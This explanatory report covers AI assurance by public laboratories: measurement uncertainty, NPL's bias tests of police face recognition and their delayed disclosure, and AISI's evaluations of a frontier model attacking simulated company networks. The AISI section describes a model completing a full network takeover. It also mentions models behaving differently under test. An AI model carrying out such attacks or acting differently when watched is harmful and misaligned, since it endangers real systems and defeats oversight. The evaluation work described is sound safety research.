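# Public engineering laboratories and their role in AI assurance

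## What engineering laboratories and AI safety institutes do

Engineering laboratories are publicly funded research bodies that mainly measure, test or build technology. Germany, Britain, the United States and France all founded national ones between 1887 and 1901, when makers of electrical equipment and precision parts needed shared standards for the volt and the millimetre. Their successors test thermometers, aircraft, power grids and, increasingly, products that contain AI. In November 2023 governments began to found AI safety institutes, also called frontier institutes, which work only on AI. They mainly study frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached.

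Engineering laboratories and AI safety institutes both contribute to AI assurance, which means gathering and communicating evidence that an AI system is fit for a stated use, by testing, audit, certification or monitoring. An engineering laboratory usually starts from a use, such as reading a mammogram or steering a bus, and checks whether a system is good enough for it. An AI safety institute, by contrast, tends to start from a model and tries to identify its capabilities, including unwanted ones.

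### Four kinds of engineering laboratory

A national metrology institute maintains its country's measurement standards (metrology is the science of measurement). Britain has the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the United States the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Germany the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (PTB). Governments pay for the core work. For example, the British science ministry's National Measurement System programmes funded the NPL report *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Adel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025). Their customers are calibration laboratories, instrument makers, regulators and manufacturers, many of them small firms. NPL's *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning* predicts that, for AI, most interest will come from industries that are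 already strictly regulated, such as healthcare, pharmaceuticals, aerospace and finance.

Testing and certification laboratories assess products for a fee. Manufacturers pay France's Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE) to test and certify goods, while the state supports its metrology. LNE is also France's national metrology institute. These categories describe functions, and one organisation can perform several.

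Aerospace and energy laboratories own equipment that few private firms would build. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) operates research aircraft and instrumented roads, largely with public money, and works for ministries, space agencies and industry. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California belongs to the US Department of Energy, whose nuclear weapons programme is the laboratory's main funder and customer.

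Contract research organisations have to compete for much of their income. Germany's Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, an association of applied research institutes, gets roughly 30% of its research budget as a base grant and wins the rest project by project from companies and public programmes. TNO, its Dutch counterpart, also combines a government grant with contracts.

A laboratory's funding affects whose questions it answers. A laboratory that relies on manufacturers' fees has access to their products, but it also has a commercial reason to keep them as clients. NPL argues that metrology institutes can work across competing companies without self-interest affecting the result. That seems fair, but a laboratory funded by a government grant still needs someone to give it a system to test.

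### The frontier institutes

On 26 October 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that his government would found the world's first AI Safety Institute. He explained in the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) that the country had to understand what each new model could do, across risks from bias and misinformation to "the most extreme risks of all". The institute opened on 2 November, at the close of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team that had spent four months hiring people able to evaluate frontier models.

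The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes the institute's mission as preventing surprise from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. Ministers expected powerful new models the following year and wanted tests in place before their launch, so that developers would not be "marking their own homework" on safety. Such pre-deployment testing depends on access that the developer grants. The announcement also recorded partnerships with Singapore and with a new US AI Safety Institute. The US institute is part of NIST and is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The UK renamed its own institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

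Britain already had a national laboratory with more than a century's practice in testing, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL). The AI Safety Institute's launch announcement doesn't mention NPL, but names the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, as a close partner. One plausible explanation is the need for speed. NPL concedes that the thoroughness of metrology can make rapid development difficult, and that metrology institutes have less money and fewer staff than large technology companies. There were also few settled methods of AI evaluation for the new institute to adopt. More than two years later, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* still described consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

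### One product from test to assurance

People use testing, evaluation, certification, accreditation and assurance loosely, and a medical device helps to show how they differ. DERM, from the British company Skin Analytics, is used to detect skin cancer. A health worker photographs a suspicious lesion through a magnifying lens on a smartphone, and a fixed algorithm assigns the image to one of seven categories, choosing the more serious category where features overlap. If DERM labels the lesion benign, the patient leaves the urgent cancer pathway. Otherwise a dermatologist reviews the case.

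ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. For DERM, the most important characteristics are sensitivity, the share of cancers it flags, and specificity, the share of harmless lesions it clears. In one real-world study, DERM's sensitivity was 94.0%, compared with 97.0% for dermatologists working from images. In another, it was 96.0%, compared with 93.8% for dermatologists who saw the patient in person.

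Evaluation is deciding what such numbers mean for a particular use. In a British government framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, testing generates the evidence and evaluation interprets it. (Usage varies. The same framework also reserves "testing" for the whole system and "evaluation" for the model inside it, and frontier institutes commonly call the tests themselves evaluations.) The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on what to adopt, evaluated DERM. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) points out that neither study formally tested for equivalence. The face-to-face study treated one dermatologist's opinion as the correct answer for every lesion that was not biopsied.

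NICE's clinical experts also worried that DERM might only move patients from the urgent queue to the ordinary one, without freeing any dermatologist's time. Adel and colleagues would class that as a matter of validation, which is checking whether a system solves the right problem for its user. They use verification to mean checking whether the system meets its specification, which a device can do without solving the user's problem.

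Conformity assessment is the demonstration "that specified requirements are fulfilled". It is called certification when an independent third party issues the resulting statement and declaration when the maker issues it. DERM carries a European CE mark in class III, the class with the heaviest scrutiny. According to EUPATI's *Notified Bodies and Conformity assessment*, a device in that class needs approval from a notified body, an outside certifier that audits the manufacturer's quality system and reviews its technical files and clinical evaluation.

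Skin Analytics' *DERM makes medical history* presented the mark as the first legal authorisation for an AI to make clinical decisions on skin cancer without oversight, and cited 99.8% accuracy in ruling out cancer. NICE reports that only 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer, so a tool that called every lesion benign would be right 94% of the time. With a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 73%, both in the range NICE reports, about 99.7% of the lesions the tool cleared would be free of cancer, but it would still miss three in every hundred cancers. The company's figure probably measures the same thing, so it may reassure patients more than the tool's miss rate would.

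Accreditation is formal confirmation that a laboratory or certifier is competent and impartial in specific tasks. *Accreditation vs Certification*, from UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, gives the example of a laboratory accredited to find COVID-19 antigens in saliva swabs, which is not thereby accredited for other samples or other antigens. In DERM's case, accreditation matters most at the hospital laboratory that examines the biopsy, because its findings determine whether DERM was right. Medical laboratories can be accredited under the ISO 15189 standard. The notified body faces a comparable check called designation. According to *Designation of notified bodies*, from Fimea, the Finnish medicines regulator, this requires a joint evaluation by authorities from three EU states and final approval at European level.

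Assurance includes all of this work and the follow-up. NICE allowed the NHS to use DERM for three years on condition that its accuracy is regularly monitored, a health professional reviews people with black or brown skin, and the company confirms each year that it is collecting the missing evidence. NICE can withdraw the guidance if the company does not confirm this. HospiMedica International's *CE-Marked Smartphone AI Enables Autonomous Skin Cancer Assessment at Point of Care* (June 2026) reported a newer version, DERM Zero, that works on a standard smartphone and has its own class III mark. Results from images taken through the special lens do not automatically apply to this version.

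Much of this apparatus depends on a stated requirement. An institute that explores what a frontier model can do when there is no requirement to meet is testing and evaluating the model, but not doing conformity assessment as ISO/IEC defines it.

### Traceability and measurement uncertainty

Metrologists want a measurement to have a known connection to an agreed reference (traceability) and a stated range within which the true value probably lies (uncertainty). Traceability requires a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations, each contributing to the measurement uncertainty", according to JCGM's *metrological traceability* entry in the international vocabulary of metrology.

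A hospital, for example, compares its thermometer with a calibration laboratory's, which that laboratory has compared with NPL's, which NPL has compared with its realisation of the international temperature scale. If the three comparisons, from the top down, have uncertainties of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05 °C, and their errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squares, or 0.051 °C. Nearly all of it comes from the hospital's own comparison, so a better national standard would not help this hospital. JCGM's caution that a traceable result may still be too uncertain for its purpose, or contain mistakes, also applies to AI.

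NPL proposes to apply traceability to the life cycle of an AI system, so that users can quantify their confidence in its data and algorithms. Some of this uses the word in a looser sense. JCGM warns that people also use "traceability" for the history of a document or a sample, and a record of where training data came from is traceability in that sense, with no agreed unit at the top and no stated uncertainty at each link. The strict sense applies to some parts of the problem, such as measuring skin tone. DERM's studies used the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin into types. The clinical experts advising NICE preferred spectrophotometry, which measures melanin more accurately and uses an instrument that a laboratory can calibrate.

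For most AI tests the easiest part of the uncertainty to calculate is sampling error, the luck of which tasks happened to be in the test. Suppose a model passes 180 of 200 tasks, a score of 90%. A standard method is the Wilson interval, where k is the number of tasks passed, n the number of tasks in the test and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

$$\frac{k + z^2/2 \pm z\sqrt{k(n-k)/n + z^2/4}}{n + z^2}$$

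With k = 180 and n = 200, the Wilson interval runs from 85.1% to 93.4%. If evaluators drew many fresh sets of 200 tasks from the same pool and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the model's true pass rate on the pool. The simpler textbook formula gives a similar range here, 85.8% to 94.2%, but it is unreliable when the pass rate is close to 0% or 100%. For 200 passes out of 200, it gives 100% with no uncertainty, while Wilson gives 98.1% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for this reason when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions.

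The calculation assumes that the 200 tasks are independent. If they were 20 problems in ten near-identical versions each, and the model passed or failed all versions of a problem together, the result would be equivalent to 18 passes out of 20, with an interval of about 70% to 97%. Such clustering is common. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how language models play strategic games, recomputed its intervals to account for related trials, and those for individual models were a median of 4.1 times wider.

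Even a correct interval doesn't show whether the tasks resemble real use. Suppose 160 of the 200 tasks were routine and 40 were hard, and the model passed 156 of the routine tasks and 24 of the hard ones, for a total of 180. If half the tasks in real use are hard, the model will pass about 79% of all tasks, well below the bottom of the interval. Testing more tasks in the same proportions would narrow the interval without correcting the overestimate.

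In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, NIST statisticians Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) apply explicit statistical models to benchmark results. According to the trade outlet ExecutiveGov, they separate accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across a broader population of similar questions. This distinction makes results clearer, but it doesn't establish whether those questions reflect the conditions in which a system will be used, such as a hospital or a street.

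Two studies of DERM show the gap with real patients. Its specificity was 73.3% (95% interval 69.9% to 76.4%) in one study and 45.0% (39.5% to 50.6%) in the other. The intervals are far apart, so chance alone does not explain the difference. Neither interval can be assumed to hold for people with black skin, who made up 1% of the participants in one study and none in the other.

### Three claims for the older laboratories

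If the hard part is knowing whether a test resembles real use, engineering laboratories should be able to help. Advocates say the laboratories' strengths are their test facilities, experience with standards, and access to the domains where people use AI. The cases from Britain, France, the United States, Germany and the European standards bodies test these claims.

The claim about facilities is most plausible when the AI is part of a physical system. A test track or a controlled lighting rig can reproduce conditions that a set of stored images leaves out. Testing a chatbot mostly requires computing power and skilled staff, so a century of experience building instruments is less of an advantage. NPL claims more broadly that metrology institutes can serve as a central, independent resource for testing AI and can supply benchmark datasets built from calibrated measurements.

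Engineering laboratories with experience in standards know how to write down a method so that others can repeat it and get the same result. The National Physical Laboratory helped to found Britain's AI Standards Hub with the British Standards Institution and the Alan Turing Institute. Standards-setting may be too slow for AI, since a method can be out of date before a committee has agreed on it.

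Domain access depends on long relationships with hospitals, manufacturers and regulators. NPL cites European projects on heart traces, mammograms, wearable sensors and pollen counts. These are research collaborations, which do not necessarily lead to results that change whether anyone buys a system or switches it off. NPL thinks metrology institutes like itself would be unwise to compete with large technology companies, and it expects other organisations to handle the continuing conformity assessment of AI algorithms. It also says that most institutes will need partners to study an AI system's effects on people and organisations.

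## The National Physical Laboratory's test of police face recognition

Police in Britain can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, such as a still from a shop's security camera, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. They search the photographs with Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5, which the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, bought for them. Forces make around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of NPL's test of the software. The Home Office commissioned NPL in winter 2023 to measure how accurate the software is and whether it makes more mistakes with some groups of people than with others.

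Police call the technique retrospective facial recognition because they use it after an event, not on a live crowd. The software scores how alike two faces are and returns a list of the closest custody photographs. A trained operator looks through the list and passes any convincing match to an investigating officer, who is supposed to look for other evidence. Someone who isn't the person in the shop's picture may become a suspect because their old custody photograph appears on the list.

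### How NPL ran the test

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) needed pictures of people whose identity was certain. The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, had collected a suitable set in 2022 to test a rival product, NEC's NeoFace. NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) explains that the 401 volunteers came from agencies for actors and extras and, for the under-18s, from the police cadets. They were aged 12 to 76, and 168 described themselves as white, 111 as black, 98 as Asian and 24 as mixed or other ethnicity. The set's 3,914 pictures are custody-style portraits, smartphone pictures, ordinary digital photographs and selfies.

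NPL added one custody-style portrait of each volunteer to a gallery of about 180,000 real custody photographs from the Metropolitan Police, with about 30,000 each of Asian, black and white women and men. It then searched the gallery using the remaining 3,513 pictures of the volunteers, known as probes. These searches were "mated", meaning that the gallery contained a portrait of the person in the probe. NPL also ran 3,914 "non-mated" searches, each with the volunteer's own portrait left out of the gallery, so any face the software returned was wrong.

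The two kinds of search give the two error measures that NPL reports, the true-positive identification rate (TPIR) and the false-positive identification rate (FPIR):

$$\text{TPIR}(N,R,T)=\frac{\text{mated searches that return the right person}}{\text{all mated searches}}$$

$$\text{FPIR}(N,T)=\frac{\text{non-mated searches that return anyone at all}}{\text{all non-mated searches}}$$

N is the number of photographs in the gallery, and R is the number of faces the software may return. T is the face-match threshold, the similarity score a photograph must reach to be returned. Raising the threshold removes false returns but also loses some true ones.

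### Results by threshold

With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 mated searches. It ranked the right person second in two others and could not process the last picture. That is close to perfect, but without a threshold the software returns somebody every time, including when the person is not in the gallery. The false returns only become informative once there is a threshold:

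| Threshold | True matches returned | False returns per 1,000 non-mated searches: white | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.4 | 40 | 55 | 99 |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 24 | 186 | 237 | 385 |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 116 | 437 | 510 | 716 |

The figures that newspapers and officials quote come from the 0.80 row. There, the false-positive rate, meaning the share of searches for people not in the gallery that returned a wrong face, was 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for black subjects. Among black subjects, it was 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men. The rate was also higher for younger people, at 5.2% for ages 21 to 29 compared with 0.1% above 41.

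These numbers should be quoted with the threshold, because the ratio between the groups depends heavily on it. At 0.80 the rate for black subjects was nearly 140 times the rate for white subjects. At 0.75 it was about 10 times as high, and at 0.70 about 4 times, although the gap grew from 5 percentage points at 0.80 to 39 at 0.70. The ratio at 0.80 is also imprecise. The standard error on the white rate is 0.04 points, as large as the rate itself, which is what one would see if a single white volunteer had produced every false return. It is much more certain that the rates differ. The standard error on the black rate is 1.5 points, so a rough 95% range is 2.5% to 8.5%, far above any plausible rate for the white volunteers.

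(NPL seems to have allowed for the clustering of several pictures from each volunteer, since its standard error on the overall rate is about twice what 3,914 independent searches would give.)

Raising the threshold to 0.90 eliminated false returns in the test, but the rate of missed matches also differed between groups. At that threshold, the software found 98% of Asian subjects, 91% of white subjects and 87% of black subjects.

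NPL's report doesn't give the setting that police use in real searches. The Home Office wrote that "at the operational setting used by police" the software would return a true match in over 99% of searches. NPL measured 97.4% at a setting of 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.80, so a setting that achieves over 99% on these pictures should be about 0.80 or lower. NPL found large differences between groups in that range. The Home Office described the same finding as a higher chance of error for some groups "in a limited set of circumstances".

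### How closely the test resembled a police search

All the volunteers' pictures were sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. The police work with frames from security cameras, dashcams and doorbells, but NPL did not test such images. It notes that scores change with image quality and that the threshold may need adjusting accordingly. The 99% figure is therefore probably optimistic for faces that are blurred and partly covered by a hood.

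The gallery was also about a hundredth the size of the police database. Each extra photograph adds a chance of a false match, so the police should see more false returns than NPL did at the same threshold. The effect on the gap between groups is harder to work out, because the software mostly confuses people of the same sex and ethnicity, and NPL's gallery had equal numbers from each group. In the arrest figures that NPL cites for 2020 to 2022, white men account for about 69% of arrests across the six groups and black women for 1%. If custody photographs follow the same pattern, a police search would compare a white man's photograph with over 400 times as many white men as in NPL's gallery, and a black woman's with about six times as many black women. On that rough estimate, false returns would rise for every group but most steeply for white men, and the gap in practice could be much narrower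 than in the 0.80 row.

NPL did part of this calculation itself. It kept the balanced gallery but reweighted the searches to match the mix of people arrested. Asian men are 7% of those arrested, but at a threshold of 0.70 they made up 27% of the wrong faces at the top of the list. Black women made up 9%. NPL concluded that the mix of people police search for can affect the balance of wrong faces more than bias in the algorithm does.

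### What the customer did with the result

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, according to *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey's investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, based on internal documents. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered them to raise the match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained of getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the order the following month.

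The forces may have been right, but the published evidence can't settle it. In NPL's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost about 7 true matches in every 100. In police use, three-quarters of the searches that had produced a possible match stopped producing one. Perhaps most of the lost matches were wrong, and the higher threshold was correctly removing them. Or perhaps poor pictures give true matches low scores, and the police were losing real suspects. To find out, someone would have to check how many of the lost leads were correct, or repeat the test with the kind of pictures police actually submit. Without either, the council gave more weight to the number of leads, whose quality was unknown, than to the measured bias.

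Meanwhile the searches became more routine. In 2025 the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, urged forces to "fully exploit" retrospective face recognition and to check the images from every investigation against the available databases before closing it, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*.

The Home Office published NPL's report, *Facial recognition technology tests* (2025), on 4 December 2025. The public thus learned of the finding nearly 15 months after the police chiefs did. On the same day, the Home Office opened a consultation on new laws for police face recognition. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, had heard about the bias only the week before. *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called it "disappointing that we had not previously been told", given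 the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, wrote that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design".

Wilding and Boffey found that Home Office tests in 2022, before NPL's report, had already recorded more false positives for women than for men, and performance that varied between racial groups. NPL added a controlled comparison with stated error rates, on the exact version of the software that police were using. An outside researcher could hardly have done this, because it required 180,000 custody photographs as well as the software. NIST's long-running face-recognition evaluations depend on the algorithms that developers choose to submit. Cognitec told Biometric Update that the version police were using, 5.5, was out of date and that later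 releases, up to 5.9, had significantly reduced the bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*).

Access to the police domain made the finding possible. But the customer that provided this access also decided when to publish, and the police could change the threshold whatever NPL had found. Commissioned testing generally has this weakness. Nothing suggests that the Home Office influenced the measurements, and the report clearly states the differences between groups. The problem arose afterwards, because the people entitled to object did not know there was anything to object to. A contract requiring NPL to send its results to the ICO, or to publish them by a fixed date, would have addressed most of this problem without making NPL a regulator.

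Others can also misapply a laboratory's published results. Essex Police planned to set its live face-recognition cameras at "0.6 or above" to keep errors even across groups. The campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that the figure came from NPL's test of NEC's algorithm, while Essex was using one from Corsight, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. Different algorithms score on different scales, so a safe threshold for one cannot be assumed safe for another. Science and Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports that when NPL tested the Corsight algorithm, it found no significant differences between groups at thresholds of 55 and 63.

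### The Home Office's reply and the replacement algorithm

The Home Office replied that its safeguards had always been in place. Under these safeguards, police must treat search results as intelligence, not evidence. A trained user and an investigating officer must both review every possible match, and neither may act on a match alone. The police reissued their training and guidance. The Home Office asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces use the technology, and it bought a new algorithm from Idemia.

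The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) had already tested the new algorithm on the same pictures. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that the algorithm ranked the right person first in all 3,513 mated searches. The lowest score for a true match was 3,981 and the highest for a false one was 3,051, so any threshold between the two gave no missed or false matches for any group.

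Idemia's algorithm also did better outside that range. At a threshold where 2.0% of all non-mated searches returned a wrong face, the rate was 1.5% for white subjects and 2.4% for black subjects. At a similar overall rate of 2.7%, Cognitec's rates were 0.04% for white subjects and 5.5% for black subjects. Idemia's much smaller gap is the best argument for the Home Office's plan.

A perfect score also means the test was too easy to reveal the new algorithm's limits. Even if none of the 60 black women and girls in the set triggers a false return, the Wilson interval for the share of black women and girls who would do so extends up to 6%. A much larger database will contain closer lookalikes, and worse pictures will lower the scores of true matches, so the gap between 3,051 and 3,981 may shrink or close in use.

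NPL counts a system as equitable if its error rates don't differ between groups, if the differences aren't statistically significant, or if they have no real consequence for the people concerned. Statistical significance is a weak standard here because there were so few volunteers. At a looser setting, the new algorithm returned a wrong face for 6.6% of black subjects and 3.5% of white subjects, but the difference was not significant.

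As with the old algorithm, the outcome will depend on the threshold. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test says that NPL's evidence will inform the recommended settings and that the Home Office will monitor the service. It also says policing can consider changes to the national settings "as a matter of operational policy", which leaves the police free to repeat what they did in 2024.

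### The position in late 2026

HMICFRS published its inspection on 11 November 2026, and its findings weakened the Home Office's reply. Some investigators did not know that search results were intelligence and required further enquiries before any action, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. Users also submitted blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, which NPL's test did not include. The inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

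NPL stated in its report that its evaluation did not cover checks by human operators. That was reasonable for a test of software, but the Home Office's main defence therefore rested on a part of the system that NPL had not measured. The inspectorate's evidence shows lapses, but not how often operators catch the software's mistakes. Someone could measure that by giving trained officers lists that include faces known to be wrong and counting how many of those faces they accept.

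CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a page from a company that sells face-comparison software, cites the inspectorate's count of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. The share was 56% before the brief threshold change in 2024. The two figures may not cover the same searches, but the increase doesn't suggest a stricter threshold.

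The police chiefs' documents recorded no reports of wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025. Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* has since described how police arrested a man named Choudhury over a burglary 100 miles away, although he offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton that day. Police had his photograph only because they had wrongly arrested him in 2021. This single case does not show how often false matches lead to wrongful arrests.

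Since its complaint, the ICO has audited five forces' use of face recognition and made 107 recommendations, which the forces accepted in full or in part, as Local Government Lawyer reported in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. The regulator's advice includes checking that systems are accurate and reducing the risk of bias.

The replacement is late. In December 2025 the Home Office expected to begin operational testing early in 2026 and to have the new algorithm in service that year. In its 4 November announcement, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), it said the algorithm would be available for forces to roll out "from next year". Forces will therefore probably have used the Cognitec algorithm for more than two years after their chiefs learned of its bias. The announcement also describes the new algorithm as proven to be "without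 bias", a stronger claim than NPL made.

The government also plans a law requiring rigorous, independent tests for bias in any technology the police use, and a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against forces that don't comply. The announcement doesn't specify who would commission the tests or who would have to see the results. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, had said in December 2025 that oversight depends on the timely publication of research. The *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) welcomes the plan, but asks who will decide whether a technology works well enough to use, and whether the watchdog will have the money and expertise it needs.

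## Two British bodies: the AI Security Institute and the Centre for AI Measurement

The British government pays two bodies to work out how to test highly capable AI. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In January 2026 DSIT also hired the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) to set up a Centre for AI Measurement. AISI has far more money and sees new models before the public does, while NPL specialises in measurements that other people can repeat.

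### AISI's money, staff and access

AISI puts its funding at £66 million a year. It has more than 100 technical staff, with experience from AI companies, universities and non-profit laboratories. It also has more than £15 million to give in grants, and it has priority access to national computing programmes worth over £1.5 billion. Its researchers study whether AI helps people carry out cyberattacks, how well developers' safeguards prevent misuse, whether models behave as intended, and how people could keep control of models that don't.

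Funding alone would not get AISI a model before its release, because AISI has no legal power to demand one. In the written answer *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2025), then AI minister, told Parliament that AISI had tested over 30 models since its founding, all "in voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers". In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) describe how the White House asked the leading American developers in September 2026 to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days.

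NPL had a more secure position when it tested police face recognition, because its customer, the Home Office, already had the software. No British body owns the models that AISI tests, so AISI depends on the goodwill of the companies it examines and, as the 17 days showed, of their government.

### An evaluation from start to finish

In April 2026 AISI published its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American company Anthropic had let it examine before release. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers only the risk that a model could carry out cyberattacks by itself. AISI has tracked this risk since 2023 and has had to replace its tests as models improved. It began by questioning chatbots, moved on to short hacking puzzles and then built whole networks for models to attack. Cyberattacks suit testing because evaluators can build realistic targets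 instead of attacking someone's real systems.

The short puzzles are "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. AISI grades the tasks from non-expert to expert level. Each one tests one skill in isolation, whereas a real attack may need dozens of steps across many machines. To get closer to a real attack, AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. A second simulated network, Cooling Tower, includes the kind of technology that runs industrial equipment.

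AISI then tried to get the model to perform at its best, which evaluators call capability elicitation. It told the model to attack, gave it access to the network and let it work for a long time, up to 50 million tokens for each attempt at a harder puzzle and 100 million for each attempt at a network. (A token is a fragment of text, often part of a word, that a model reads or writes.) AISI ran each puzzle five times and The Last Ones ten times.

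A program scored each attempt by checking whether the model had found the right flag or, on The Last Ones, by counting how many of the 32 steps it had completed. Automatic scoring avoids arguments about the quality of an answer, but a failed attempt doesn't always mean that the model lacked the ability. The model may have refused the task, or one of its tools may have broken. An earlier AISI project, *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, examined 6,390 records of test runs and found problems of both kinds.

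Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, completing all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

Ten attempts give only a rough success rate. The 95% Wilson interval for 3 successes out of 10 runs from 11% to 60%. For a dangerous capability, though, the exact rate may matter less than the fact that the model succeeded at all, because an attacker can often try again. With a 30% chance of success each time, ten independent attempts would produce at least one success 97% of the time. Even at 11% the figure would be about 69%. (A defended network would be less forgiving, since a failed attempt might alert the people guarding it.)

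AISI's test networks had no active defenders and few of the usual security tools, and Mythos Preview was not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI therefore wrote that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had got inside, and that it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos Preview also failed to complete Cooling Tower, but it got stuck on the ordinary office computers there, so the failure is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

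AISI responded to its findings by urging organisations to install security updates, restrict access and keep proper logs. It also pointed them to a scheme run by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence body. AISI did not report whether the findings had affected Anthropic's plans for the model.

About a month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported on a newer version of the same model. The newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10, though the difference could be due to chance. It also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. A test result can go out of date while the product's name stays the same.

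In all such tests, models may behave differently than they would otherwise, and evaluators must secure the test environment. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) covers the second problem.

### How much effort a test should allow

The limit on tokens can determine the result of an evaluation. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests in which AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, each gave recent models much larger token budgets than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. With the lower limit, evaluators would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability.

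Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so further gains get steadily more expensive. An attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 puzzles would cost about $3,500 for each model. That is very little next to £66 million a year, so the main expense is probably the people who design the tests and interpret the results.

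AISI researchers later looked beyond hacking. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, used seven sets of tasks in software, mathematics, medicine, general expert knowledge and cybersecurity. On the five sets outside cybersecurity they compared six models under the same conditions:

- Each model could use between 5 million and 30 million tokens per attempt, 10 to 1,000 times more than such tests usually allow.
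- When the record of its work grew too long, the model wrote a summary and continued from that.
- It could submit up to 999 answers. In one version of the test it learned only that its answer had been saved, and in the other it learned whether the answer was right.

The larger budgets helped a great deal in software, mathematics and expert knowledge, but much less on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where every model stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI attributes the difference to whether a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying out an attack. Telling a model when it is right is fairly realistic in tests of cyberattacks, because a real attacker finds out at once whether an attack has worked. A patient who asks a chatbot about a symptom can't provide that feedback, so a score that relied on it would overstate the model's ability.

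McFadyen and colleagues concluded that scores are "protocol-dependent" and that evaluators should publish a curve of performance against budget, not a single number. They also found that newer models make better use of large budgets than older ones do, so a fixed limit will most understate the performance of the newest models, which are the ones governments worry about.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows how much the token limit can affect a test result. AISI summarises a model's hacking ability as a time horizon, the length of task, measured in human expert time, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best recent models, the time horizon was about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. In February 2026 AISI had estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the sevenfold difference in time horizon is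 about 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress.

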